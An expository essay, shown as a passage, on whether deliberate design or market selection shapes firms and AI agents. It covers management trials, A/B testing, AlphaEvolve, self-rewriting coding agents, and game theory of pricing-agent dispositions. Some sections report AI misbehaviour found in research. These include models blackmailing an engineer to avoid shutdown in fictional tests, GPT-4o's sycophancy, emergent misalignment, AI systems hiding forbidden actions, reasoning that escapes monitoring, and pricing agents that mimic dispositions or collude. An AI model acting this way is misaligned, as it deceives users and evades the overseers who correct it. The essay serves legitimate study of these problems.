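|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Average shares | 65% | 10% | none | 25% |

Change within plants accounted for half to two thirds of the growth, and the replacement of old plants by new ones for about a quarter. The cross term is hard to interpret because it may reflect plants whose engineers made an improvement that customers then rewarded. In that case, design and selection both contributed, and there is no natural way to divide that part of the growth between them.

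Foster and colleagues found that plant openings and closures contribute more over longer periods, because selection and learning have had time to widen the gap between the plants that open and those that close. Someone who looked only at yearly changes would therefore underestimate selection.

The same three economists got a very different result in a 2006 study of US retailing in the 1990s. They found that nearly all the growth in labour productivity came from more productive shops opening and much less productive ones closing. But much of this replacement took place within chains, which opened some branches and closed others, so managers at head office may have planned it.

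Foster, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, compared several newer ways of estimating how much shifts between US manufacturing plants contribute to productivity growth. The contribution was significant under every method, but its size varied. Claims that one process is twice as important as the other are therefore doubtful unless several methods support them.

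### Why change within firms is not proof of foresight

The within-plant share, like the transmission term, includes every change that happens inside a plant, so it doesn't measure deliberate design alone. A shop may become more productive because its manager copied a rival without knowing why the rival's method worked. Its staff may have become faster with practice, like the workers on the aircraft that Alchian studied, or it may have had a good year. Where economists measure output by sales revenue, even a rise in the price of shoes can look like an increase in the shop's productivity.

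In one of the studies that Foster and colleagues review, plants with advanced technologies tended to be highly productive, but adopting those technologies was only weakly related to later improvement. Perhaps well-run plants are more likely to buy new machines. An economist who saw the machines and the high productivity together might therefore give the engineers too much credit for the productivity.

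Selection among a firm's practices can also appear as change within the firm. If a factory tries ten ways of cutting leather and keeps the fastest, its productivity rises even if nobody could have guessed which would be fastest. To find out what deliberate change contributes, researchers need to make such a change in some plants and compare them with plants where they did not.

### A trial in Indian textile plants

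Nicholas Bloom and colleagues ran an experiment with 17 weaving firms near Mumbai, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They assigned 14 plants at random to receive management consulting and used 6 more as a comparison group. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in every plant, then four months in the 14 treated plants helping managers adopt 38 practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines before they broke down and tracking yarn stocks.

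The treated plants increased their use of these practices by about 38 percentage points, compared with 12 in the other plants. Their productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants than the comparison firms. The consultants had chosen the practices expecting them to help, so this is strong evidence that directed variation can raise productivity. But the sample was small, and the foresight came from paid outsiders, not the firms' own managers.

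The trial also raises the question of why badly run firms had survived. Bloom and colleagues concluded that many owners had not known about the practices or had doubted they would be profitable. Competition had not forced them to find out, partly because owners seldom trusted anyone outside the family to run a plant. A firm's size depended more on how many male relatives the owner had than on how well he managed it. Winter's requirement that profitable firms expand was therefore only weakly met.

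Bloom and three colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used more of these than the comparison plants did and still performed better. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had demonstrably spread to other firms in the study.

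If the plants dropped practices at a steady rate, they lost roughly 7 per cent of them each year. That is slow enough for selection to favour firms with good practices, provided those firms grow. The reasons people gave most often for dropping a practice included a manager leaving and the directors having no time for it, so some of these routines depended on the people who had introduced them.

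## How well designers foresee the effects of their changes

The consultants in the Indian textile trial correctly expected 38 practices to raise productivity. But these were familiar ways to improve a factory, such as recording defects and servicing machines, and designers often have to try changes whose effects nobody has measured. If those changes turned out no better than guesses, Penrose's appeal to managers' foresight would be much weaker.

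### Directed in intention, blind in effect

When an engineer writes an aggressive pricing rule because she expects it to raise profit, the variation is directed. It is still blind in Campbell's sense, meaning uncorrelated with success, if the rules she expects to succeed do no better than the ones she expects to fail.

To measure a designer's foresight, a firm needs results for the ideas she would have rejected as well as the ones she favours. For example, two engineers might each sort 200 changes to a pricing agent into 100 promising and 100 unpromising ones, and their firm could then test them all.

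| | Promising changes that raise profit | Unpromising changes that raise profit | Correlation between expectation and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.25 |
| Second engineer | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0 |

Each engineer's list contains 40 changes that work. Only 30 of the first engineer's 100 favourites work, but that is three times the success rate of the changes she would have rejected. The second engineer chooses changes just as deliberately, but they are blind in effect because they are no more likely to work than the rejected ones.

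Firms rarely test ideas that nobody believes in, so they know only how often the promising ones succeed. That success rate can make designers look worse than they are, because firms have no rate for random changes to compare it with. Changing characters in a pricing program at random would usually stop it from running, so an engineer whose changes help one time in ten may know a great deal about pricing.

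### What online experiments show

Large web companies test many of their ideas in controlled experiments, or A/B tests. They randomly assign users to see either the existing version of a page or a changed one, and compare what the two groups do. Teams build a feature because they think it will be useful, so the results show how often informed people are right.

Ronny Kohavi founded the team that ran such experiments at Microsoft. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) reported in a presentation that about a third of the ideas tested there produced a statistically significant improvement, a third made no significant difference and a third did significant harm. According to a passage quoted in Bytepawn's *Real-world experiments*, the Microsoft researchers looked at well-run experiments meant to improve a key measure, such as the share of users who click on a result, and counted a success only if that measure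 improved.

Other companies have reported lower rates. GrowthBook, which makes software for such experiments, collected the figures below, along with the share of apparent successes that are probably flukes.

| Company or product | Ideas that succeeded | Successes that are probably flukes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% | 22% |

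The last column follows if a test detects 80 per cent of real improvements and gives false positives for 2.5 per cent of useless changes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas work. The tests would detect 80 of them and give false positives for about 22 of the other 900, so about a fifth of the apparent successes would be flukes. That share rises as good ideas become rarer, so a firm can place less trust in a single successful test.

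At Airbnb, Kohavi's team tested 250 ideas for improving search, and only 20 (8 per cent) worked, according to an interview published by AB Tasty. Chance could have moved that percentage by three or four points either way. AB Tasty and GrowthBook both sell testing tools and benefit if people distrust their own intuition, but their figures agree with what Kohavi and his colleagues published while running experiments for their employers. The studies behind GrowthBook's table date from 2006 to 2020, so they do not show whether engineers who use today's language models predict any better.

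Engineers can't be ranked by these rates, because a low success rate can reflect past success or a willingness to test long shots. Buteau's *Lessons from Ronny Kohavi* quotes Kohavi as saying that Bing's failure rate was around 85 per cent after his colleagues had been optimizing it for a while. Earlier designers had already made the easy improvements. GrowthBook adds that Microsoft's teams worked hard to refine ideas before testing them, which raised their success rate.

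Still, the ideas at Microsoft did harm about as often as they did good. Suppose a firm has 30 ideas. Ten would each raise profit by $10,000, ten would change nothing, and ten would each lower profit by $10,000. If the firm launches all 30, it gains nothing. If it tests them and launches only the ten that work, it gains $100,000, less the cost of testing. The engineers' foresight supplied the ten good ideas, but the firm makes a net gain only because it also selects among the 30.

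A firm selects changes by its own criterion, which may differ from the market's. For example, it may adopt a change that increases clicks in a test lasting a few weeks but drives customers away over several years.

### Letting a language model propose the changes

Engineers can now automate both the proposals and the tests. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that works as follows:

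1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. The system picks one earlier version to improve and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes specific edits.
4. The system applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it, often starting with easy tests so that weak versions drop out early.
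5. It stores promising versions in a database and starts again.

In one example, the language model has to improve a program that classifies images. It suggests a larger network, which should learn more complex features, and a change to the training method that should stop the network from just memorizing its examples. If these reasons explain the edits, the variation is directed. The system still tests every edit, which Novikov and colleagues say protects it from the model's incorrect suggestions.

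AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

Comparing AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch, suggests how much good proposals help. FunSearch needed millions of proposals from small language models and did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and its results improve as the underlying model does. Better foresight therefore seems to replace many trials, though not all of them. AlphaEvolve also gives its model more information and tests each version for longer, so foresight doesn't account for the whole reduction in trials.

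Designers can also trade quality for quantity. AlphaEvolve uses a fast model to produce a broad range of ideas and a slower, stronger one for more insightful suggestions (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a way of using AlphaEvolve in which the language model designs a search strategy and leaves most of the trials to a simpler program, which can run many of them with little computing power for each. A directed proposal may then contain thousands of blind trials.

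Selection still cannot make up for poor proposals. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that, in one case, 100 rounds of this kind of search raised a program's score only from 0.791 to 0.797. The score improved much more when the system searched the scientific literature for ideas before editing and used a separate agent to fix errors. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system of the same type, reports that the combination of components mattered more than any single one, based on tests that removed them one at a time.

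### Agents that rewrite themselves

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will be an improvement. Such a machine would have perfect foresight about its own changes and would never need to try one out. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. For example, an extra tool might help one coding agent but hinder another. Their system therefore tests changes instead of requiring proof that they will help.

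The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. In each round, it selects an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads its test records, proposes a new feature for itself and writes the code. The system then tests the modified agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

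The original agent solved 20 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the improvements carried over to other language models and to Polyglot, a test in several programming languages.

| How the agent evolved | How Zhang and colleagues tested it | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
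|---|---|---|---|
| On SWE-bench | SWE-bench, same language model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| On SWE-bench | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| On SWE-bench | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| On SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| On Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| On Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agents improved on tests that were not used to select them, so they had not merely adapted to one set of questions. But the gains varied widely, and scores on one test would have been a poor guide to how much the agents gained on another.

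Two further experiments bear on whether good proposals make selection unnecessary. In one, Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so each agent could modify only the latest working version. Good proposals were not enough, since the same language model proposed the changes but progress was worse because one bad change made later improvements harder. In the other, only the original agent made modifications. Performance rose and then levelled off, which suggests that the evolved agents in the full system had become better designers. Neither experiment replaced the language model's proposals with random edits, so they do not show how much its foresight contributed.

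The best agent's ancestry includes two changes that lowered the score. A system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both, along with everything later built on them. So test scores were also an imperfect guide to what an agent's descendants would achieve. People chose the benchmarks, so the selection was directed as well as the variation, as Boudry points out in the dispute over breeding.

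A 2026 successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, is meant to correct for this. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by the performance of a clade, an agent together with all its descendants. An agent that solves 35 per cent of problems but has descendants that solve 55 per cent would look more promising than one that solves 40 per cent and has descendants that do no better. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another 2026 system, Hyperagents, in which agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves.

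Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, later used a similar search to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception and flattery. Each AI agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes and used the scores to choose what to do next. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop their own methods. The agents' best methods did better than the researchers' methods, and giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help.

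This result suggests that where a good test exists, experts' initial ideas may matter less than the ability to try many. It does not show that the agents had more foresight than the people, since the best method from a long search may depend more on the number of trials than on the quality of the first guess. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But Anthropic, which supported the work, cautions that these tests only approximate real misbehaviour and that nobody checked whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

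### When training changes more than intended

An engineer who edits a pricing rule can read what she has changed. If she fine-tunes a neural network, whose weights affect many behaviours at once, she has to predict how it will generalize to situations that differ from its training. In *Alignment and distrust*, Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as calling this the fundamental challenge of AI alignment.

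Emergent misalignment is an extreme case of a narrow change having broad effects that its designers had little reason to expect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The models learned to do this, but they also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for ways to predict or avoid the broader misalignment. They varied how fast the model learned, hoping to find a version that learned the narrow task equally well but became less misaligned, and found no strong examples. They had more success with prediction, as a model's internal activity when it read a question before fine-tuning gave some indication of how well it would behave on that question afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted this activity in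 similar ways for the training questions and the unrelated ones, which may help explain why the misalignment spreads. If such measurements become reliable, engineers could foresee side effects that they now discover only by testing.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, had a less extreme side effect. It made the model markedly more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

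OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for responses users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the model even more agreeable. Engineers could have judged each change correctly and still been wrong about the combination.

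OpenAI had intended its model to avoid sycophancy. Its published specification discourages it, and Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, as saying that the model clearly had "different goals than they want for it." OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, and Hendrycks had warned of it in 2023, but they did not predict that this update would cause it.

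OpenAI also missed the problem in testing. Its usual evaluations looked good but did not measure sycophancy, and an A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. A/B tests can show a web company when its engineers have guessed wrong, but here the measure of success favoured the trait that OpenAI did not want.

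The company corrected the problem quickly by comparison. It finished the release on a Friday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

### Training that carried over

Some training has good effects well beyond its examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests. In one test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it can blackmail him.

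The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, generating about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model did the right thing and training Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This helped surprisingly little. Rewriting the examples so that the model also explained its ethical reasons helped much more. The researchers then trained the model on conversations that looked less relevant, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice.

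| Training examples | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader automated audit, whereas training on the tests themselves did not reduce misbehaviour in audits that Kutasov and colleagues had held back. A developer who looked only at the original tests would have thought that both methods had solved the problem.

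Small changes in the training text had large effects. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of 1. Leaving out another step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised it only to 2 per cent. The researchers found much of this by comparing many versions of the training data, a process they call one of the most important parts of their work.

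But the researchers' foresight improved. After the advice worked, they guessed that it had taught the model ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. They therefore expected training on documents about the constitution to help too, even though these looked nothing like the tests. The training did help, and in one experiment a large set of such documents, combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Bickhard and Campbell would expect foresight to arise this way, from earlier trials and errors. The researchers still do not fully understand why documents work better than conversations with the same content.

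Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. "Often" is not a measured rate, and the two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had found that only a few of the methods they studied carried over well. Together, the accounts suggest that a developer should not expect the good effects of training to carry over to new contexts just because the training is careful.

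Designers also struggle to predict how widely a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Training on insecure code changed far more behaviour than one would expect, and training on thousands of ethical dilemmas changed less. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for understanding how models work internally, calls the whole process "guess-and-check". It has a commercial reason to say so, but it also acknowledges that developers can predict some things well, such as how a model's overall performance improves with size.

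### Predicting, detecting and correcting

Designers change websites, programs and trained models with particular effects in mind. The three differ in how well designers predict the effects of a change and in what happens when a prediction is wrong.

| Kind of change | Foresight | How designers detect a failure | How they correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web features | Most ideas fail to improve their target measure | Controlled experiments | They do not launch the feature |
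| Automated program edits | Useful enough to save many trials, but unreliable for any one edit | Automatic scoring | They return to an earlier version |
| Fine-tuning | Often good for the trained behaviour, poor for side effects | Tests, audits and users' complaints | They retrain the model or restore its old weights |

A firm that predicts badly but tests well can do better than one with more foresight and no tests. Suppose 60 of a firm's 100 changes each raise its profit by $10,000 and 40 each lower it by the same amount. If the firm launches them all, it gains $200,000. Of a rival's 100 changes, 33 help and 33 harm by the same $10,000 each, and 34 do nothing. If the rival tests them and launches 26 of the helpful changes and one of the harmful ones, it gains $250,000 before the cost of testing. An economist who looked only at the changes each firm launched would probably conclude that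 the rival's engineers had more foresight.

For selection arguments, a designer's failure to detect the effects of her changes matters more than a failure to predict them. If she predicts badly but detects her mistakes, she can still steer her firm or her agents wherever she wants, though it takes more attempts. If she misses a trait in testing, selection for or against it is left to customers and competitors, who may favour it, as users favoured flattery in their ratings.

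Misbehaviour by AI systems may also become harder to detect. Developers now catch some of it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and he wants developers to inspect models' internal activity more often. Anthropic's interpretability team has already used this approach to investigate cases where AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

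Even a failure that designers detect may be hard to reverse. OpenAI could withdraw its update in about a day because it controlled every copy of the model. A seller could restore a pricing agent's old weights just as quickly, but if the new agent had already started a price war, the seller's rivals might have retrained their own agents in response.

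## Whether designers and markets pick the same strategic disposition

When a seller installs a new pricing agent, its rivals may change their behaviour. A seller who foresees this may choose an agent partly for its effect on rivals. If the seller doesn't foresee it, the market may still favour agents that happen to influence rivals to the seller's advantage. Economists have modelled both processes, and under some conditions they produce the same disposition, a lasting tendency built into an agent, such as its objective or learning rule.

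### Delegation and indirect evolution

In strategic delegation, an owner deliberately gives her agent an objective that differs from her own. John Vickers analysed this in 1985, and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) modelled owners who write pay contracts for their managers. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner pays her manager more for extra output than that output adds to profit, because a rival that expects the manager to produce a lot will produce less.

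The indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, replaces the owner's choice with selection. As *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) summarizes it, preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines fitness, and fitness determines which preferences spread. Agents still act sensibly given their objectives, but nobody has to choose those objectives for their effect on rivals.

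### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit. If they make *Q* units in total, the price is 40 − *Q* dollars. Each firm's agent chooses a quantity, and its owner can make it act as if a unit cost *k* dollars instead of 10. Agent *i* then chooses *q*ᵢ to maximize

(40 − *q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ − *k*ᵢ)*q*ᵢ.

Its best reply to the rival's output is *q*ᵢ = (40 − *k*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ)/2. If both agents choose best replies, each makes

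*q*ᵢ = (40 − 2*k*ᵢ + *k*ⱼ)/3.

Agents that use the true cost make 10 units each. The price is $20, and each firm earns $100.

Now suppose the agents can see each other's *k* before they choose. If one owner lowers her agent's *k* from 10 to 9, the agent makes 10.67 units. She would lose $0.44 if the rival still made 10 units, but the rival cuts its output to 9.67. This raises the price and adds $3.56 to her profit, bringing it to $103.11.

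Her true profit for any pair of choices is

(10 + *k*ᵢ + *k*ⱼ)(40 − 2*k*ᵢ + *k*ⱼ)/9,

which is largest when *k*ᵢ = 5 − *k*ⱼ/4. If both owners follow this formula, *k* = 5 − *k*/4, so both choose 4. Each firm makes 12 units, the price falls to $16, and each earns $72.

| | Rival's agent uses 10 | Rival's agent uses 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent uses 10 | $100 | $64 |
| Own agent uses 4 | $112 | $72 |

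An owner earns more with 4 than with 10 whatever her rival does, but both owners would earn more if neither could commit her agent this way.

### Selection among visible types

Suppose instead that *k* varies blindly across a large population of firms. Firms meet in random pairs, their agents can see each other's *k*, and the more profitable firms grow faster. If every agent uses 4, a rare agent with a different *k* earns

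72 − 2(*k* − 4)²/9.

If every agent uses 4, each earns $72 and a rare variant always earns less, so no variant can spread. If every agent uses 10, a rare agent that uses 4 earns $112 while the others earn $100, so it spreads. In a population with an average of *m*, the type that earns most is 5 − *m*/4. This is the same as the owner's formula, so a population with enough variety moves from 10 to 4, and profits fall from $100 to $72.

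The results match because an owner looks for the objective that earns the most against her rivals' objectives, and selection in a large population preserves whichever objective earns the most. If an objective earns strictly more than any alternative when everyone else has adopted it, an owner will choose it too, and selection will preserve it.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove a much more general result. In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's objective, some amount of distortion raises the player's true payoff when others can see it. The reason is the same as in the example, where a small distortion cost the firm $0.44 directly but gained it $3.56 through the rival's response. So if more successful types spread, players who maximize their true payoffs will not be the only ones left.

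Heifetz and colleagues use this result against Alchian and Friedman. In the two-firm game, an economist who assumed that the surviving firms maximize true profit would wrongly predict a price of $20 instead of $16. The objection is weak in a market of thousands of small shops, because no shop can influence the others much.

The best visible disposition is not always an aggressive one. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms sell differentiated goods and compete on price, owners make their managers less aggressive. Suppose each seller's sales equal 32 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and a unit costs $10. Profit maximizers charge $17.33 and earn $107.56 each. If the owners can visibly commit their agents to treat the cost as a different figure, both choose $11. The agents then charge $18 and each seller earns $112, because a rival that sees a milder agent raises its own price.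 Selection among visible types would also lead to agents that treat the cost as $11. Whether pricing agents become aggressive may therefore depend more on how rivals respond than on whether anyone designed them.

### When designers have different options

Design and selection can give different answers if they have different dispositions to choose from. Dufwenberg and Güth (1997), in *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation*, compared the two in a market with two firms. In their selection model, sellers care about profit plus a bonus for each unit they sell. If the highest price anyone would pay is 1, the stable bonus is

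1/(5 + 5*c* + *c*²),

where *c* measures how fast the cost of an extra unit rises with output. As *c* approaches zero, the bonus approaches a fifth. In the two-firm game above, the gap between the highest price and the cost is $30, and a fifth of that is $6. A bonus of $6 a unit has the same effect as treating a cost of $10 as $4.

In their delegation model, an agent pays the production costs and receives a salary plus a bonus for each unit sold. The agent's best output then depends only on its own bonus, whatever the rival does. By choosing the bonus, an owner in effect chooses a fixed quantity, and both owners end up with the same output as plain profit maximizers. Selection leads to sales 9 per cent higher than the profit maximizers' when *c* is 1, and almost 20 per cent higher when *c* is close to zero.

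This difference comes mainly from the contracts. If the blind variants in the two-firm game were fixed quantities instead of objectives, selection would also settle at 10 units each. In their published article, *Indirect evolution vs. strategic delegation*, Dufwenberg and Güth (1999) are more cautious and ask when the two approaches lead to similar outcomes. An engineer who can program how an agent responds to rivals has more options than an owner who can only set a sales bonus, so the engineer's choices are more likely to match the result of selection among objectives.

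### When rivals cannot see the disposition

Commitment brings no gain if rivals cannot see it. Suppose every firm's agent uses the true cost of 10, and one firm secretly has its agent use 4 instead. That agent makes 13 units, but its rival expects an ordinary agent and still makes 10, so the firm earns $91 instead of $100. If everyone uses 4, an agent that secretly uses 10 makes 9 units and earns $81, more than the usual $72. Plain profit maximizers therefore spread, and a designer has no reason to install anything else. In their 2007 models of how preferences evolve, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya varied what players could observe and also found no such advantage from hidden preferences.

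Partial visibility gives results in between. Suppose the two agents see each other's *k* with probability *v*, and otherwise each assumes that it faces a typical rival. Both design and selection then settle at

*k* = (90 − 50*v*)/(9 + *v*).

| Probability that agents see each other's *k* | Stable *k* | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | $100 |
| 10% | 9.34 | $97.70 |
| 50% | 6.84 | $87.30 |
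| 100% | 4 | $72 |

Even a small chance of being seen moves the result slightly away from 10. Pardo (2017) reports in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* that Dekel and colleagues found that a signal which fully reveals a rival's preferences can destabilize an otherwise stable outcome, even if the signal is very rare. Pardo shows that an almost uninformative signal cannot do so, however often players receive it. A rare chance to read a rival's code in full could therefore matter more than a constant supply of vague information about it.

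Visibility also creates an incentive to deceive. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) discusses mimics, which signal a useful disposition without having it. In the two-firm game, an agent that seems to use a unit cost of 4 but uses 10 can make a plain profit maximizer cut its output to 8. The mimic then makes 11 units and earns $121, compared with $112 for an agent that really uses 4. If mimics become common, rivals will stop believing the signal.

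AI agents may be easier to commit to a policy than human managers. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) notes that AI makes an agent's policy more directly programmable, though people may still not fully specify what they want. It models agents with machine-enforced mandates, where verification affects which commitments the other side can respond to. Publishing an agent's weights would not make a commitment credible if rivals couldn't check that the seller was using them.

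### When only two firms compete to survive

Selection gives a different answer if there are only two firms and the one with the higher profit survives. A firm can then gain by hurting its rival more than itself, as Schaffer's argument about market power implies. The difference between the two firms' profits is

(10 + *k*ᵢ + *k*ⱼ)(*k*ⱼ − *k*ᵢ)/3.

This is largest at *k*ᵢ = −5, whatever disposition the rival has. An agent with this disposition acts as if it were paid $5 for each unit it makes. Two such agents make 15 units each, which lowers the price to the $10 cost, so neither firm makes a profit.

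Against a rival that uses 4, an agent that uses −5 earns $54 and the rival earns $27, so the agent wins if they are the only two firms. In a large population where the others use 4, it would decline, because the others earn $72 when they meet one another.

An owner who wants profit would not normally have her agent use a cost of −5, but she might do so for a while if she expected her rival to close. Once the rival closed, she could have the agent use the true cost again, make 15 units and earn $225 as a monopolist. If nobody changed the winning agent, it would make 22.5 units and earn only $168.75.

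### What designers can do with foresight

Two owners may also foresee that if both use aggressive agents, each owner's profit will fall from $100 to $72. If both start with profit-maximizing agents, one owner can gain $12.50 in the first year by having her agent treat the cost as $2.50. But if this leads both owners to have their agents treat it as $4 from then on, her profit in every later year will be $28 below the original $100. A patient owner may therefore keep a profit-maximizing agent even without an agreement. If the owners did agree on their agents' objectives, they would do best to have both agents treat the cost as $17.50, which would earn each owner $112.50, although competition law may forbid this.

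Selection cannot anticipate a loss, but it can produce similar restraint if agents often meet copies of themselves. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), which relates the evolution of learning rules to indirect evolution, notes that preferences for behaving morally can evolve when similar players tend to meet. In the two-firm game, if a share *r* of an agent's encounters are with its own copies, the stable disposition is

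*k* = (20 + 50*r*)/(5 − *r*).

This is 10 if half the encounters are with copies, and 17.5 if all of them are. A software company could create these conditions by renting the same agent to competing clients. High prices would then not be evidence that the sellers had agreed on them or that anyone had planned them.

Designers may also have aims other than profit, such as protecting the firm's reputation. An owner who refuses to install an aggressive agent earns $64 against a rival whose agent uses 4, so she can keep refusing only if her firm can survive on that amount.

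### Studies in which firms choose algorithms

Recent work on pricing algorithms treats a firm's choice of algorithm as a move in a game. Designers may make that choice deliberately, even though the algorithms themselves often learn by trial and error.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski et al., 2025) assumes foresighted designers who each choose the best reply to the other's settings. Their agents set prices using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action will eventually earn. In each round, the seller with the lower price wins all the customers. Designers choose how fast the agent learns, how often it tries a random price and how much weight it gives to future profits. With ten possible values for each setting, there are a million pairs of agents, and the researchers simulated each pair 40 times for 40,000 rounds.

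Carissimo and colleagues found a single equilibrium, in which both designers chose the same settings. The agents tried random prices about 28 per cent of the time, and average profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Much higher prices required the designers to choose their settings jointly, which the researchers call orchestration. They did not model selection, but if the equilibrium settings do strictly better than any others against a rival using the same settings, selection in a large population would preserve them too.

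Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, also look for equilibria among rational choices, but they find more collusion. Each firm chooses a type of trained agent and a rule for how it adapts to its opponent. The paper's Q-learning agents played for 10,000 rounds, roughly three months if prices change every 15 minutes. When the firms had equal costs, profits in one equilibrium were about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and in another they were about 50 per cent of the way. Some agents based on GPT-5 mini came close to full collusion in shorter games with four possible prices.

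One reason for the difference may be that training is free in Luo and colleagues' model, while designers bear the cost of learning in Carissimo and colleagues' model. Collusion also largely broke down when one firm's cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1, because the lower-cost firm had more to gain from undercutting.

Luo and colleagues' results also show why testing agents against copies of themselves can mislead a designer. Q-learning agents that started with random estimates reached about 65 per cent collusion with their own kind, but most of the trained agents could exploit them. Where there are several equilibria, foresighted designers might aim for the most profitable one, while the result of selection would depend on which agents were common at the start.

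*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) takes firms' choice of learning algorithms as given and studies what happens afterward. It reports den Boer and colleagues' argument that Q-learning may not be a stable choice, because foresighted firms will choose something else if rivals can exploit an algorithm while it is still learning. Evidence that two Q-learning algorithms would collude therefore doesn't show that firms would install them.

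In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) let foresighted firms choose only how fast their agents learn. Each agent sets a high or a low price and gradually shifts towards whichever earns more. The low price always earns more, so both agents end up charging it, but the firms also count the profits they earn before then.

In one example, each firm earns 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other earns −3. A firm therefore gains 1 by switching to the low price against a high-priced rival and 2 against a low-priced one. An agent that cuts its price quickly gives its rival a stronger reason to cut too, which ends the profitable period sooner. When both agents start with a 90 per cent chance of charging the high price, the best learning rate against a rival with a rate of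 1 is about 0.91. In equilibrium, both firms choose a rate of about 0.48.

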